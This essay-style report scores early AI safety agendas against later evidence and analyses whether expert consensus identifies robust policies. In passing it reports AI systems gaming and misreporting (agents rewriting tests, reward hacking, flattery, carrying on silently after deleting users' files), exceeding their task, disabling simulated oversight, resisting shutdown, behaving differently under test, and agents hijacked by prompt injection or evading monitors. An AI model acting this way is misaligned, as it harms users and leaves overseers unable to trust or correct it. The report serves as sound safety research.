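| 2016 | Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2016 | Safe exploration | Open | Yes | Open |
| 2016 | Distributional shift | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Economic impact | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Law and ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
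| 2015 | Verification | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Validity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Control | Yes | Yes | No |

### The five problems of 2016

**Side effects** have the clearest evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files between February 2024 and March 2026, and classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. In 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, the user could not do so fully. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 68% of the reports that described how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

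These reports do not show how common the problem is, since millions of people use such agents and few post when nothing goes wrong. Some of the 290 also concern attackers or security flaws. The closest match to the vase example is a group of 50 reports in which the agent understood its task but went beyond it. Other researchers have found the same behaviour in tests. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent noticed that a computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes its task but does damage along the way. Users may overlook the damage because the task is done.

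Amodei and colleagues had suggested penalising the robot for the changes it causes. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $s_t^{\text{null}}$ is the state if the robot had done nothing, its designers could reward

$$R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how different the two states are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The paper explains why this is hard. Doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box, and depending on the choice of $d$, a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing. Researchers developed several penalties of this kind, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites one from 2019.

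Zhong and colleagues instead left the agent's objective unchanged. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent see and undo the effects of each command. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected themselves in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can't undo harm outside the file system, such as a leaked password or a broken vase.

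**Reward hacking** is, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "a practical daily issue" for people who train such systems. The book describes a drone that earns its reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains. It also cites a 2022 definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Roughly, a stand-in reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the stand-in while lowering the true reward:

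$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are two ways of behaving and $J$ is the total reward each can expect to earn. Most practical rewards fail this test to some degree.

Reward hacking has also appeared in released products. Zhong and colleagues found coding agents that rewrote the tests instead of fixing the program, and the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a similar case. Reward hacking probably also lay behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Researchers working on the problem still cite the 2016 paper, as in *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict before training when reward hacking will start. Agents were already exploiting bugs to win video games in 2016, and Amodei and colleagues forecast that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings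 grew more complex.

On **scalable oversight**, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed showing an agent its true reward only occasionally and training a model to predict it the rest of the time. Developers now do something close to this when they train a model on people's ratings of answers and use its predictions to train a chatbot. The chatbot can then learn to exploit errors in those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes language models that give long explanations because the reward model has come to associate length with quality. Amodei and colleagues had warned that learned rewards could be exploited in this way.

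Checking an agent while it works is no easier. Zhong and colleagues write that frequent requests for permission tire users, who then approve everything or switch the requests off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main research methods, including debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four games, in which debate did best among the methods tested but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading developer using such oversight methods in production.

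The evidence on the last two problems, **safe exploration** and **distributional shift**, is thinner. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. Safe exploration was the fifth most common and distributional shift the seventh. The search ended in November 2023, so the review shows that researchers worked on both problems but not how today's systems behave. In the 2026 cases where models attacked real companies, the harm came from capability tests, not from trial and error during training, so the question of safe exploration remains open. On distributional shift, Casper and Mindermann note that models are often less cautious as agents than as chatbots. Training to refuse in one setting did not fully carry over to the other, which is the pattern Amodei and colleagues described.

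### The headings of 2015

Russell and colleagues grouped computer science research under four headings. *Verification* concerns whether engineers built the system right, *validity* whether they built the right system, *security* manipulation by outsiders, and *control* whether people can still fix a system after it starts running. Their example for validity is a vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again. This is an example of what is also called reward hacking, so evidence of reward hacking is relevant to both the 2015 and 2016 lists.

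Verification scores badly, since companies still release leading models that nobody has verified in the 2015 sense.

On security, Zhong and colleagues found 21 reports in which instructions hidden in files or web pages took over an agent. Russell and colleagues had also proposed "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and expected they might be hard to build. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposedly isolated. In 41 of the reports about coding agents, the container was a poor fit. It blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and repeated offers to work outside it pushed users to turn it off.

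The other headings work less well as forecasts because they mostly contain questions. Russell and colleagues wanted better predictions of AI's economic effects, but the estimates that the UN panel cited in July still conflict. They also asked who should be liable if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States but carmakers faced 20,000 lawsuits. Liability is still an open question in the 2026 safety report.

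The "yes" verdicts for 2015 are also less informative than those for 2016. Any networked technology would have had security problems within ten years, so the 2015 heading on security could hardly have been wrong. The 2016 prediction that agents would damage things unrelated to their task could have been wrong if developers had found a simple fix. A "no" verdict doesn't rule out progress, since nobody has solved road safety, yet cars are much safer than they were in 1960. A better score would use rates, such as harmful side effects per thousand tasks, but nobody can calculate them from the public reports.

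### What the lists missed

**Misuse of language models.** Amodei and colleagues gave misuse one line among related topics, under the heading "Abuse", with a footnote about a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system. Russell and colleagues expected AI to play a part in cyberattacks. Neither list covered attackers who use a general assistant available to millions of people and so do not have to train anything. By December 2025, Gleave (2025) had listed AI-assisted crime in *AI in 2025* among the harms that were increasingly visible. Research on misuse may have lagged. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted safety papers by risk and counted 127 on brittle internal representations, 40 on cyberattacks and 21 on weapons design.

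Amodei and colleagues came close to identifying the problem of models that notice when they are being tested. They suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and warned that a capable agent might recognize them and misbehave in less obvious ways. They also imagined their example cleaning robot hiding when people were around. But they proposed no research on the problem, which has since made some safety tests inconclusive.

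In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems from the 2016 paper and looked for a real failure that fitted each definition. For safe exploration, they used self-driving cars that companies tested or improved on public roads. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

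Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which ran a public contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over the exposure of customers' viewing records. They argue that the people who profit from a system sometimes know about its side effects and accept them, whereas a designer who forgets that a robot might break a vase gains nothing when it does. They also include harms from building a system, such as poorly paid workers labelling disturbing images. Penalising the finished agent's behaviour would not prevent those harms.

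The example chosen for oversight was IBM's Watson. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on the tool, which was trained on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred the use of patient records. When a new cancer drug changed treatment after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, Watson could not adapt. Doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients.

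Raji and Dobbe chose cases to fit the definitions, so the cases show that organisations can cause such failures, but not how often. The technical problems remain relevant. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks like distributional shift, one of the two problems Raji and Dobbe left out. The death required both a software fault and a company that did not watch its operators, and Amodei and colleagues covered only the fault. Casper and Mindermann's complaint about companies' incentives suggests that this gap still matters. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a system-safety objection to the International AI Safety Report as well.

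### An agenda that did not seek agreement

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which had no signatories. The agenda and related papers covered how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, make decisions when others can predict them, and handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. They also covered how a system could learn human values, and *corrigibility*, which means that a system does not resist people who want to correct it or switch it off.

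One problem concerns an AI that designs its own successor and will switch it on only after proving that the successor's reasoning can be trusted. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. The AI therefore cannot prove this about a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and could fully trust only weaker ones.

Under the same rule, MIRI's agenda scores lower on whether its problems have appeared in use. Companies now use AI to help build AI, but they check new models by testing rather than proof, so the problem of how a system can trust its successor has not come up in the form MIRI described. Corrigibility scores higher, because models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in the laboratory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists a study by Google DeepMind researchers of whether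 resistance to shutdown comes from self-preservation or from ambiguous instructions. The comparison is partly unfair, since MIRI was writing about superintelligence, which does not exist. Its problems could still appear, so nobody can currently tell whether the agenda was wrong or early.

The 2015 article by Russell and colleagues included many of MIRI's problems, and its long-term section cites MIRI's papers on Gödel's theorem, decision theory and corrigibility. Adding topics made room for people with different worries, as it later did in Singapore. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical and instead chose problems that were ready for experiments. Their record may owe more to this choice than to agreement, because problems that researchers could already produce in small systems were likely to reappear in larger ones. MIRI moved in the same direction in 2016 with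 another agenda, on machine learning, which included measures of an agent's impact.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a gap in the 2014 agenda, which did not directly address systems that serve several groups of people with different interests. A small group can be bolder than a large one but has fewer people to notice omissions.

### Predicting the field or shaping it

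Research followed on every topic on the lists, which could mean that the lists identified the right problems or that they influenced what people worked on. There is some evidence of influence. The Future of Life Institute's grant helped pay for the 2016 paper, and two of its authors, Christiano and Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 proposal for safety through debate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications had grown since 2016, but they attribute part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, which would have happened anyway.

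The later careers of the 2016 authors also suggest that the list did not settle the research agenda. Amodei and colleagues gave transparency, or understanding what complicated systems are doing, a single line among the topics they set aside. Chris Olah, one of those colleagues, now leads a team at Anthropic that works on it.

A problem's appearance in use is better evidence that the lists predicted it, because the papers did not cause failures such as coding agents deleting people's files. The lists still have some effect on how these failures are classified by researchers, who sort new failures into the categories they know. An agent that deletes too much could count as a side effect, a misunderstood instruction or a bad product, and people who have read the 2016 paper will probably choose "side effect".

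Two documents cannot show that lists of this kind are reliable, and they are not even independent, given the shared people and money. They are also the ones that people remember. Suppose researchers had published 20 lists of five problems around 2015, and each problem had an even chance of turning up in real use. The chance that at least one list would be right about all five is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.5^5\right)^{20} \approx 0.47.$$

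If the list that succeeded later became famous, it would look like foresight almost half the time. A fairer test would score every agenda from a given year, including the forgotten ones, under a rule fixed in advance. Singapore's organisers could do this by stating now what would count in 2035 as progress on each priority in their 2026 agenda.

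## Is agreement a good guide to what would work under any threat?

A government with a good list of problems still has to decide which measures to fund. If it doesn't know which danger is real, it might choose the measures that nearly all the experts accept, reasoning that people who fear different dangers would not all back a measure unless it helped against each danger. That reasoning is valid under certain conditions, which the AI panels meet only in part.

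### Agreement and robustness

Suppose *n* experts consider some measures, and the real danger is one of a set *S* of threat models. The *agreement* on a measure *m* is the share of experts who endorse it:

$$A(m) = \frac{\text{number of experts who endorse } m}{n}.$$

*Robustness* depends on results. Let *v*(*m*, *s*) be the good that *m* does if threat model *s* is the real one. A cautious government could judge *m* by its worst result,

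$$R(m) = \min_{s \in S} v(m,s),$$

or by its largest *regret*, which is how far it can fall short of the best available measure:

$$G(m) = \max_{s \in S}\left[\max_{m'} v(m',s) - v(m,s)\right].$$

A robust measure has a high *R* or a low *G*, and the two tests can favour different measures. Suppose measure X does 2 units of good under each of three threat models, while Y does 1 under one of them and 10 under each of the other two. X has the better worst result. But a government that wanted to limit its regret would choose Y, which at worst does 1 unit less good than X, whereas X can do 8 units less than Y.

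The argument from agreement to robustness has four premises:

1. The experts hold different threat models.
2. Each of them judges competently whether a measure would work.
3. They judge independently.
4. The threat models they hold between them include the real one.

In a strict form, this works. Suppose each expert takes one threat model seriously and endorses a measure only if it would do at least *c* units of good under that model. If every threat model in *S* has at least one expert behind it and all the experts are right, unanimous support for *m* guarantees that

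$$R(m) \geq c.$$

The guarantee holds only when agreement is unanimous. If 90 experts worry about people misusing AI and ten worry about misaligned agents, a measure that does nothing about misaligned agents could still win 90% support, which was enough for inclusion in the Asilomar principles. The ten experts' opposition would be the only sign that the measure wasn't robust to both threats.

Real experts also assign probability to more than one threat. If all 100 put a 95% probability on misuse and 5% on misaligned agents, they might all back a measure that does 10 units of good against misuse and none against agents. Its expected benefit is 9.5 units, but it would do no good if the threat turned out to be misaligned agents.

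Even in the strict case, unanimity shows only that a measure meets everyone's minimum standard. A government with a limited budget also needs to know whether another measure would do more.

### One agreed measure against three contested ones

Suppose a government has three units of effort to spend, and three experts each fear a different threat. One measure does 1 unit of good per unit of effort whichever threat is real, so all three experts back it. Measures A, B and C each do 4 units of good per unit of effort against a different threat and nothing against the other two, so each has one supporter.

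| How the government spends its effort | Threat 1 is real | Threat 2 is real | Threat 3 is real | Experts who back each measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units on the agreed measure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One unit each on A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 of 3 |

A mixture of the three measures with the least support does better than the agreed measure under every threat. It also does better on regret. Spending everything on the right contested measure would have achieved 12, and the mixture can fall short of that by 8, compared with 9 for the agreed measure.

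Each expert would prefer the mixture to the agreed measure, since the mixture does 4 units of good against the threat that worries them instead of 3. The experts could therefore all agree on the mixture, but a panel that asked about one measure at a time would never discover this.

With *k* threats and *k* units of effort, a mixture of specialised measures that each do *b* units of good beats the agreed measure only if *b* is greater than *k*. Against ten threats, each specialised measure would have to be more than ten times as effective as the general one. The mixture also does worse if its measures interfere with each other. If A, B and C each did 1 unit of harm under the two threats they weren't designed for, the mixture would achieve only 2 units of good. Going by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about open models, publishing a model's weights could be a measure that helps against one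 threat and does harm under others.

Agreement can also make a measure easier to adopt. If the government is certain to carry out the agreed measure but has only a probability *q* of carrying out each contested one, the mixture's expected result is 4*q*, which is better than the agreed measure's 3 only if *q* is above 75%. Here agreement makes the measure more likely to be carried out, but it is not evidence that the measure works. Governments do not always do what experts agree on, though, as the neglected recommendations on pandemics show.

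The best argument for the agreed measure is that the real danger may be a fourth threat that nobody listed. A, B and C might then do nothing, while the agreed measure might still help. For example, a fund for repairing hospital computers would be useful after many kinds of attack. But this argument supports choosing measures that work in many situations, and an expert panel may agree on a measure for other reasons, such as that it demands little of the panel's members.

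### What a majority of experts adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. His theorem applies to jurors who make independent errors and who each have the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of reaching the right verdict. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right rises toward certainty. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

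If jurors are worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 jurors is right only 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only 2% of the time. An expert on machine learning may be good at predicting what a model will be able to do and poor at predicting whether a ministry could enforce a rule about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that adding less competent members can make a majority less reliable, because their lower accuracy may outweigh the advantage of numbers.

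The theorem also applies only to questions whose answers don't depend on the vote. Whether screening DNA orders would stop a novice is such a question. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a government should care more about discrimination or pandemics.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Two jurors who never speak will still make the same mistake if they hear the same lying witness. Experts share evidence, training and methods, so an error by one makes errors by others more likely. Theorists can allow for this by asking how likely each juror is to be right given the shared facts. The remaining errors may then be independent, but the jurors are no longer competent in every case, because most of them will be wrong when a witness lies.

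Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a theorem for these conditions, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It assumes that the shared facts help jurors more often than they mislead them. As the group grows, its probability of being right approaches

$$P(\text{facts point to the truth}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{facts point neither way}).$$

Suppose the available evidence on some AI risk has a 70% chance of pointing the right way, a 20% chance of misleading people and a 10% chance of being neutral. Even an enormous panel would then be right only 75% of the time. Better tests would help more than adding panel members, particularly since some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

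### A hundred experts who count as three

Suppose *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

Independent experts would achieve the same precision with a smaller panel, whose size is the *effective number* of experts:

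$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a formula for how many independent experts a group with correlated errors is equivalent to. If the correlation ρ between any two experts' errors is 0.3, 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent ones. Ten experts already count as 2.7, so the other 90 add about half an expert. No group, however large, would count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

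The same loss affects votes. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of judging a measure correctly, and 60 out of 100 endorse it. If they judged independently, the vote would multiply the odds that the measure works by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{60-40} \approx 3{,}300.$$

If the panel was really worth three independent experts who split two to one, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5.

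*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) collects several measurements of the correlation between experts' judgments. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6, so by the formula they counted as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

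These figures probably exaggerate the problem. They measure how similar the experts' answers were, but the formula requires the correlation between their errors, and two forecasters may agree because both are right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) came closer to measuring that correlation. It used 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, that had forecast quantities whose true values later became known. Based on where each true value fell within each expert's stated range, the average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that level, 100 experts would count as about 2.5 independent ones. Neither source covers AI experts, whose errors could be more or less correlated. A low correlation would be surprising, though, because AI experts rely on a small body of evidence and many of them have worked on the same documents.

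Cooke also found that agreement did not predict a panel's performance. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about what lay within their ranges tended to be the most accurate when the panel's members were generally good at stating their uncertainty, and the least accurate when they were poor at it. Agreement therefore indicated a panel's quality only to someone who already knew it. These results concern numerical forecasts, so they are indirect evidence about whether experts can choose good policies.

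Panel organisers could reduce the correlation by inviting different people. According to Broomell and Budescu, the psychologist Robin Hogarth found in 1978 that the correlation among experts affects the quality of their average as much as their individual accuracy does. If *r* is the average correlation between an expert's estimates and the truth, the average of *n* experts has a correlation with the truth of

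$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

Suppose an organiser has one expert with an *r* of 0.6 and wants to add a second. If the second expert also has an *r* of 0.6, but their estimates correlate at 0.8 with the first expert's, the average of the two would have an *r* of 0.63. A weaker expert with an *r* of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.2 with the first would raise it to 0.71. An AI panel might therefore learn more from a competent hospital security engineer than from another researcher who has read the same papers.

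### Threats that the search for agreement removes

The argument also fails if the real danger isn't among the threat models the experts considered. Removing a threat model from *S* can raise a measure's worst result but never lower it, so a panel that drops an extreme scenario because its members cannot agree on it can make measures look more robust than they are.

Some climate scientists think the IPCC has done something similar. Its 2007 assessment projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model well. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which numerical estimates anchored in policymakers' minds. They thought governments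 now needed consensus less than a full exploration of the uncertainty, including extreme possibilities that consensus might exclude or downplay.

Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC author, wrote with his colleagues that a consensus finding about warming in the first IPCC assessment had helped start negotiations for the UN's climate convention. Consensus was useful for establishing that there was a problem, but less useful for deciding how bad an outcome to prepare for.

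*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter published in reply, called several of their statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. When a panel leaves out a poorly understood process, it is hard to tell whether it did so because its members disagreed or because it had no sound basis for an estimate.

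The climate scientist James Hansen blamed professional habits more than the IPCC's procedure. In an article on "scientific reticence", Hansen (2007) granted that caution has its merits but warned that too much of it about ice sheets could "lock in future disasters". Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues generalised the point in a 2013 article on climate prediction, arguing that scientists' attachment to restraint and objectivity leads them to "err on the side of least drama". If so, a group of experts could understate a danger even if its members made no compromises.

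The AI panels might have the same tendency, but the climate example doesn't show that they understate the danger. LeCun would say that dramatic scenarios receive too much attention. A government that wants to limit its regret should consider both a catastrophe and the possibility that AI turns out to be harmless, in which case an expensive halt to development would have been for nothing.

### What happened when medicine sought agreement

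The US National Institutes of Health began holding consensus conferences in 1977 to settle disputed medical questions, and had produced 118 statements by 2007. That year, the philosopher Miriam Solomon observed that nobody had checked whether their conclusions were more accurate than those of other methods. *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) reports that she also doubted such conferences produce agreement, since they aren't needed when doctors already agree and won't settle the question when the evidence is too contentious for doctors to agree.

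Stegenga, also a philosopher, proposed judging such meetings on whether they consider all the available evidence, assess it in several relevant ways, and narrow the range of opinion. He thought they often met the first two standards but struggled with the third.

His main example is a 2006 meeting on how influenza spreads, held by the Public Health Agency of Canada. Many infectious-disease physicians thought people caught the virus by touch, and cited clinical experience. Occupational health experts and some virologists were more inclined to believe it travelled through the air, and cited mathematical models, animal experiments and cases on aeroplanes. They had not agreed after two days, and similar meetings in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization did not settle the question either.

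A hospital would not have needed to wait to find out how the virus spread. Hand-washing would help if it spread by touch, and well-fitting masks and better ventilation would help if it spread through the air. A hospital that could afford all of these would be protected either way, even if no single measure had everyone's support at the meeting.

A conference can also make experts appear to agree when they don't. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the dangers of radiation. Officials of the Atomic Energy Commission had been dismissing warnings by pointing to disagreement among geneticists, so the panel had a motive to appear united. Its members' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, according to Stegenga, who draws on the historian and philosopher John Beatty. Yet the panel claimed in its report that there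 was "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions".

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, cites the same report as a case in which experts would have announced agreement whether or not it was true. He argues that people should treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that make this likely:

- *Social calibration.* The experts mean the same things by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence.
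- *Apparent consilience.* Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in their backgrounds and interests.

The 1994 UN population conference in Cairo arguably failed on calibration, because delegates could interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" in different ways. The AI panels have a similar problem with "loss of control", which the safety report and the UN panel define differently. There is some consilience, since laboratory tests and the incidents of 2026 both suggest that agents sometimes evade their developers' controls, but there is much less evidence about which measures would prevent this.

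Diversity doesn't guarantee that errors cancel out, as the history of stomach ulcers shows. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, but the usual cause is a bacterium. Miller found several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent researcher seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they would have from a short course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to try to convince his colleagues.

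The same could happen with AI safety. Companies might support voluntary audits because they cost little, officials because they can announce them quickly, and researchers because they would provide data. All three groups would then agree on audits, but none of them because they expected audits to prevent catastrophes.

Solomon drew a more radical conclusion from cases like these. She argues that scientists should agree on one theory only when it has all the empirical success, and should otherwise divide their effort among the rival theories in proportion to the success of each. She makes a shorter case for disagreement in her essay *Scientific consensus needs dissent*. If she is right, funders should not be too eager for AI safety researchers to converge on one agenda while several approaches show some promise.

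Wider participation also has drawbacks. Stegenga notes that some physicians at the influenza meeting dismissed evidence that did not come from randomised trials, so inviting them made it harder for the group to consider all the evidence. And a panel on AIDS that included every view would have to include people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, so it could not reach a consensus.

### When agreement is informative

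According to Miller, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that another person's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's disciples would agree either way, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The test also works for safety measures. If a campaign group that usually favours regulation would endorse 95% of effective measures and 80% of ineffective ones, its endorsement would raise the odds that a measure works by a factor of about 1.2. If the engineers at a company that would have to obey the rule would endorse 50% of effective measures and only 5% of ineffective ones, their endorsement would raise the odds tenfold. By this standard, support is most informative when it comes from people who would lose something, and a company's support for a rule that mainly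 burdens its smaller rivals gives a government very little evidence that the rule works.

Agreement is more informative when it comes from people with opposed expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a very different future from the one "AI 2027" describes, so when both sides oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, that is some evidence that the rule would help in either future. The evidence would be weaker if they had accepted the rule only because they gave up nothing by accepting it.

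A minority that stays in the group and still disagrees can also be useful. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that demanding unanimity harms scientific deliberation. They think a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves that discussion. They recommend *deliberative acceptance*, in which members let a view stand as the group's position while reporting accurately who still disagrees.

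The dissenting experts are the first people to ask whether a measure would work under any threat. They may object to its cost, which has no bearing on whether it would work. But they may have in mind a threat against which it would fail, and a government should know about that threat even if everyone else considers it unlikely.

### Testing robustness directly

Planners facing long-term uncertainty sometimes start by testing a plan instead of asking experts what they agree on. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. Analysts use a computer model to see how a proposed plan performs under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They look for the combinations that make the plan fail, change the plan, and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used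 the method to plan for droughts whose probability nobody can state with confidence.

The method is to work out what would have to be true for the plan to fail, instead of predicting what will happen. Suppose tests before release cost 4 units per model, 10% of models are dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. By the same cost-benefit calculation as for DNA screening, the tests are worth their cost only if they catch more than 40% of dangerous models. People who disagree about whether testing "works" can then debate whether testers would catch that many, and researchers can gather evidence on that.

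AI panels could try a simple version of this without a computer model by asking the relevant specialists for each threat model how much a measure would help *if* that threat were real. The experts would not have to agree on how likely the threat is, which is the question that divides them most. The table gives a rough idea of the result, based on weaknesses that the expert documents describe.

| Measure | Novice uses a company's chatbot to make a pathogen | Novice uses a downloaded model | Misaligned agent hides its actions |
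|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | Helps | Does nothing | Helps only if the agent cannot evade it |
| Third-party evaluation before release | Helps | Helps only if a failure delays publication of the weights | Fails if the model recognises the test |
| Screening of DNA orders | Helps | Helps | Does nothing |
| Strict limits on an agent's access | Does little | Does little | Helps |

Monitoring and third-party evaluation are among the most common measures in the consensus documents, but each may fail in at least one column of the table. DNA screening and access limits are narrower, and neither is robust on its own, but together they help in every column. The consensus documents include all four measures, but a government that read nothing else would not learn that it needs DNA screening and access limits together. The table also leaves out how much each measure helps and what it costs,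 and specialists would have to supply that information.

| Method | What experts do | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | Agree on wording | Which measures are widely acceptable | Hides who disagrees and why |
| Tested expert judgement | Give ranges, and answer questions whose answers become known | Whose forecasts deserve more weight | Needs test questions similar to the real one |
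| Robust decision making | Supply assumptions, and check the model | Where a plan fails | Depends on the model and the list of threats |

Cooke and his colleagues found good evidence for testing experts when they compared three ways of combining forecasts in 49 panels. They measured the average error on a scale where 1 means missing by the full size of the true value. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave an error of about 1,472, because a few guesses were wildly wrong. Combining the experts' full ranges and taking the middle of the result cut the error to 3.8. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions cut it to 2.2. AI panels could test their experts with questions that resolve within a year, such as how often models will pass a particular cyberattack test. But skill at forecasting test scores may not carry over to judging whether a measure would contain a rogue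 agent.

Robust decision making also has problems when applied to AI. Hydrologists can check a model of a reservoir against decades of records, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI systems. The worst-result test gives every measure the same score if the list includes a threat against which nothing works. Regret, which is how far a measure falls short of the best alternative, avoids this problem because it is zero for every measure under such a threat. But regret depends on which measures are compared, so adding one that nobody would choose can change which measure comes out ahead.

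A group with shared blind spots would produce an incomplete list of threats, just as it would produce an incomplete consensus. The organisers can at least add a threat to the list whenever one expert makes a plausible case for it, without asking the others to agree that it is likely.
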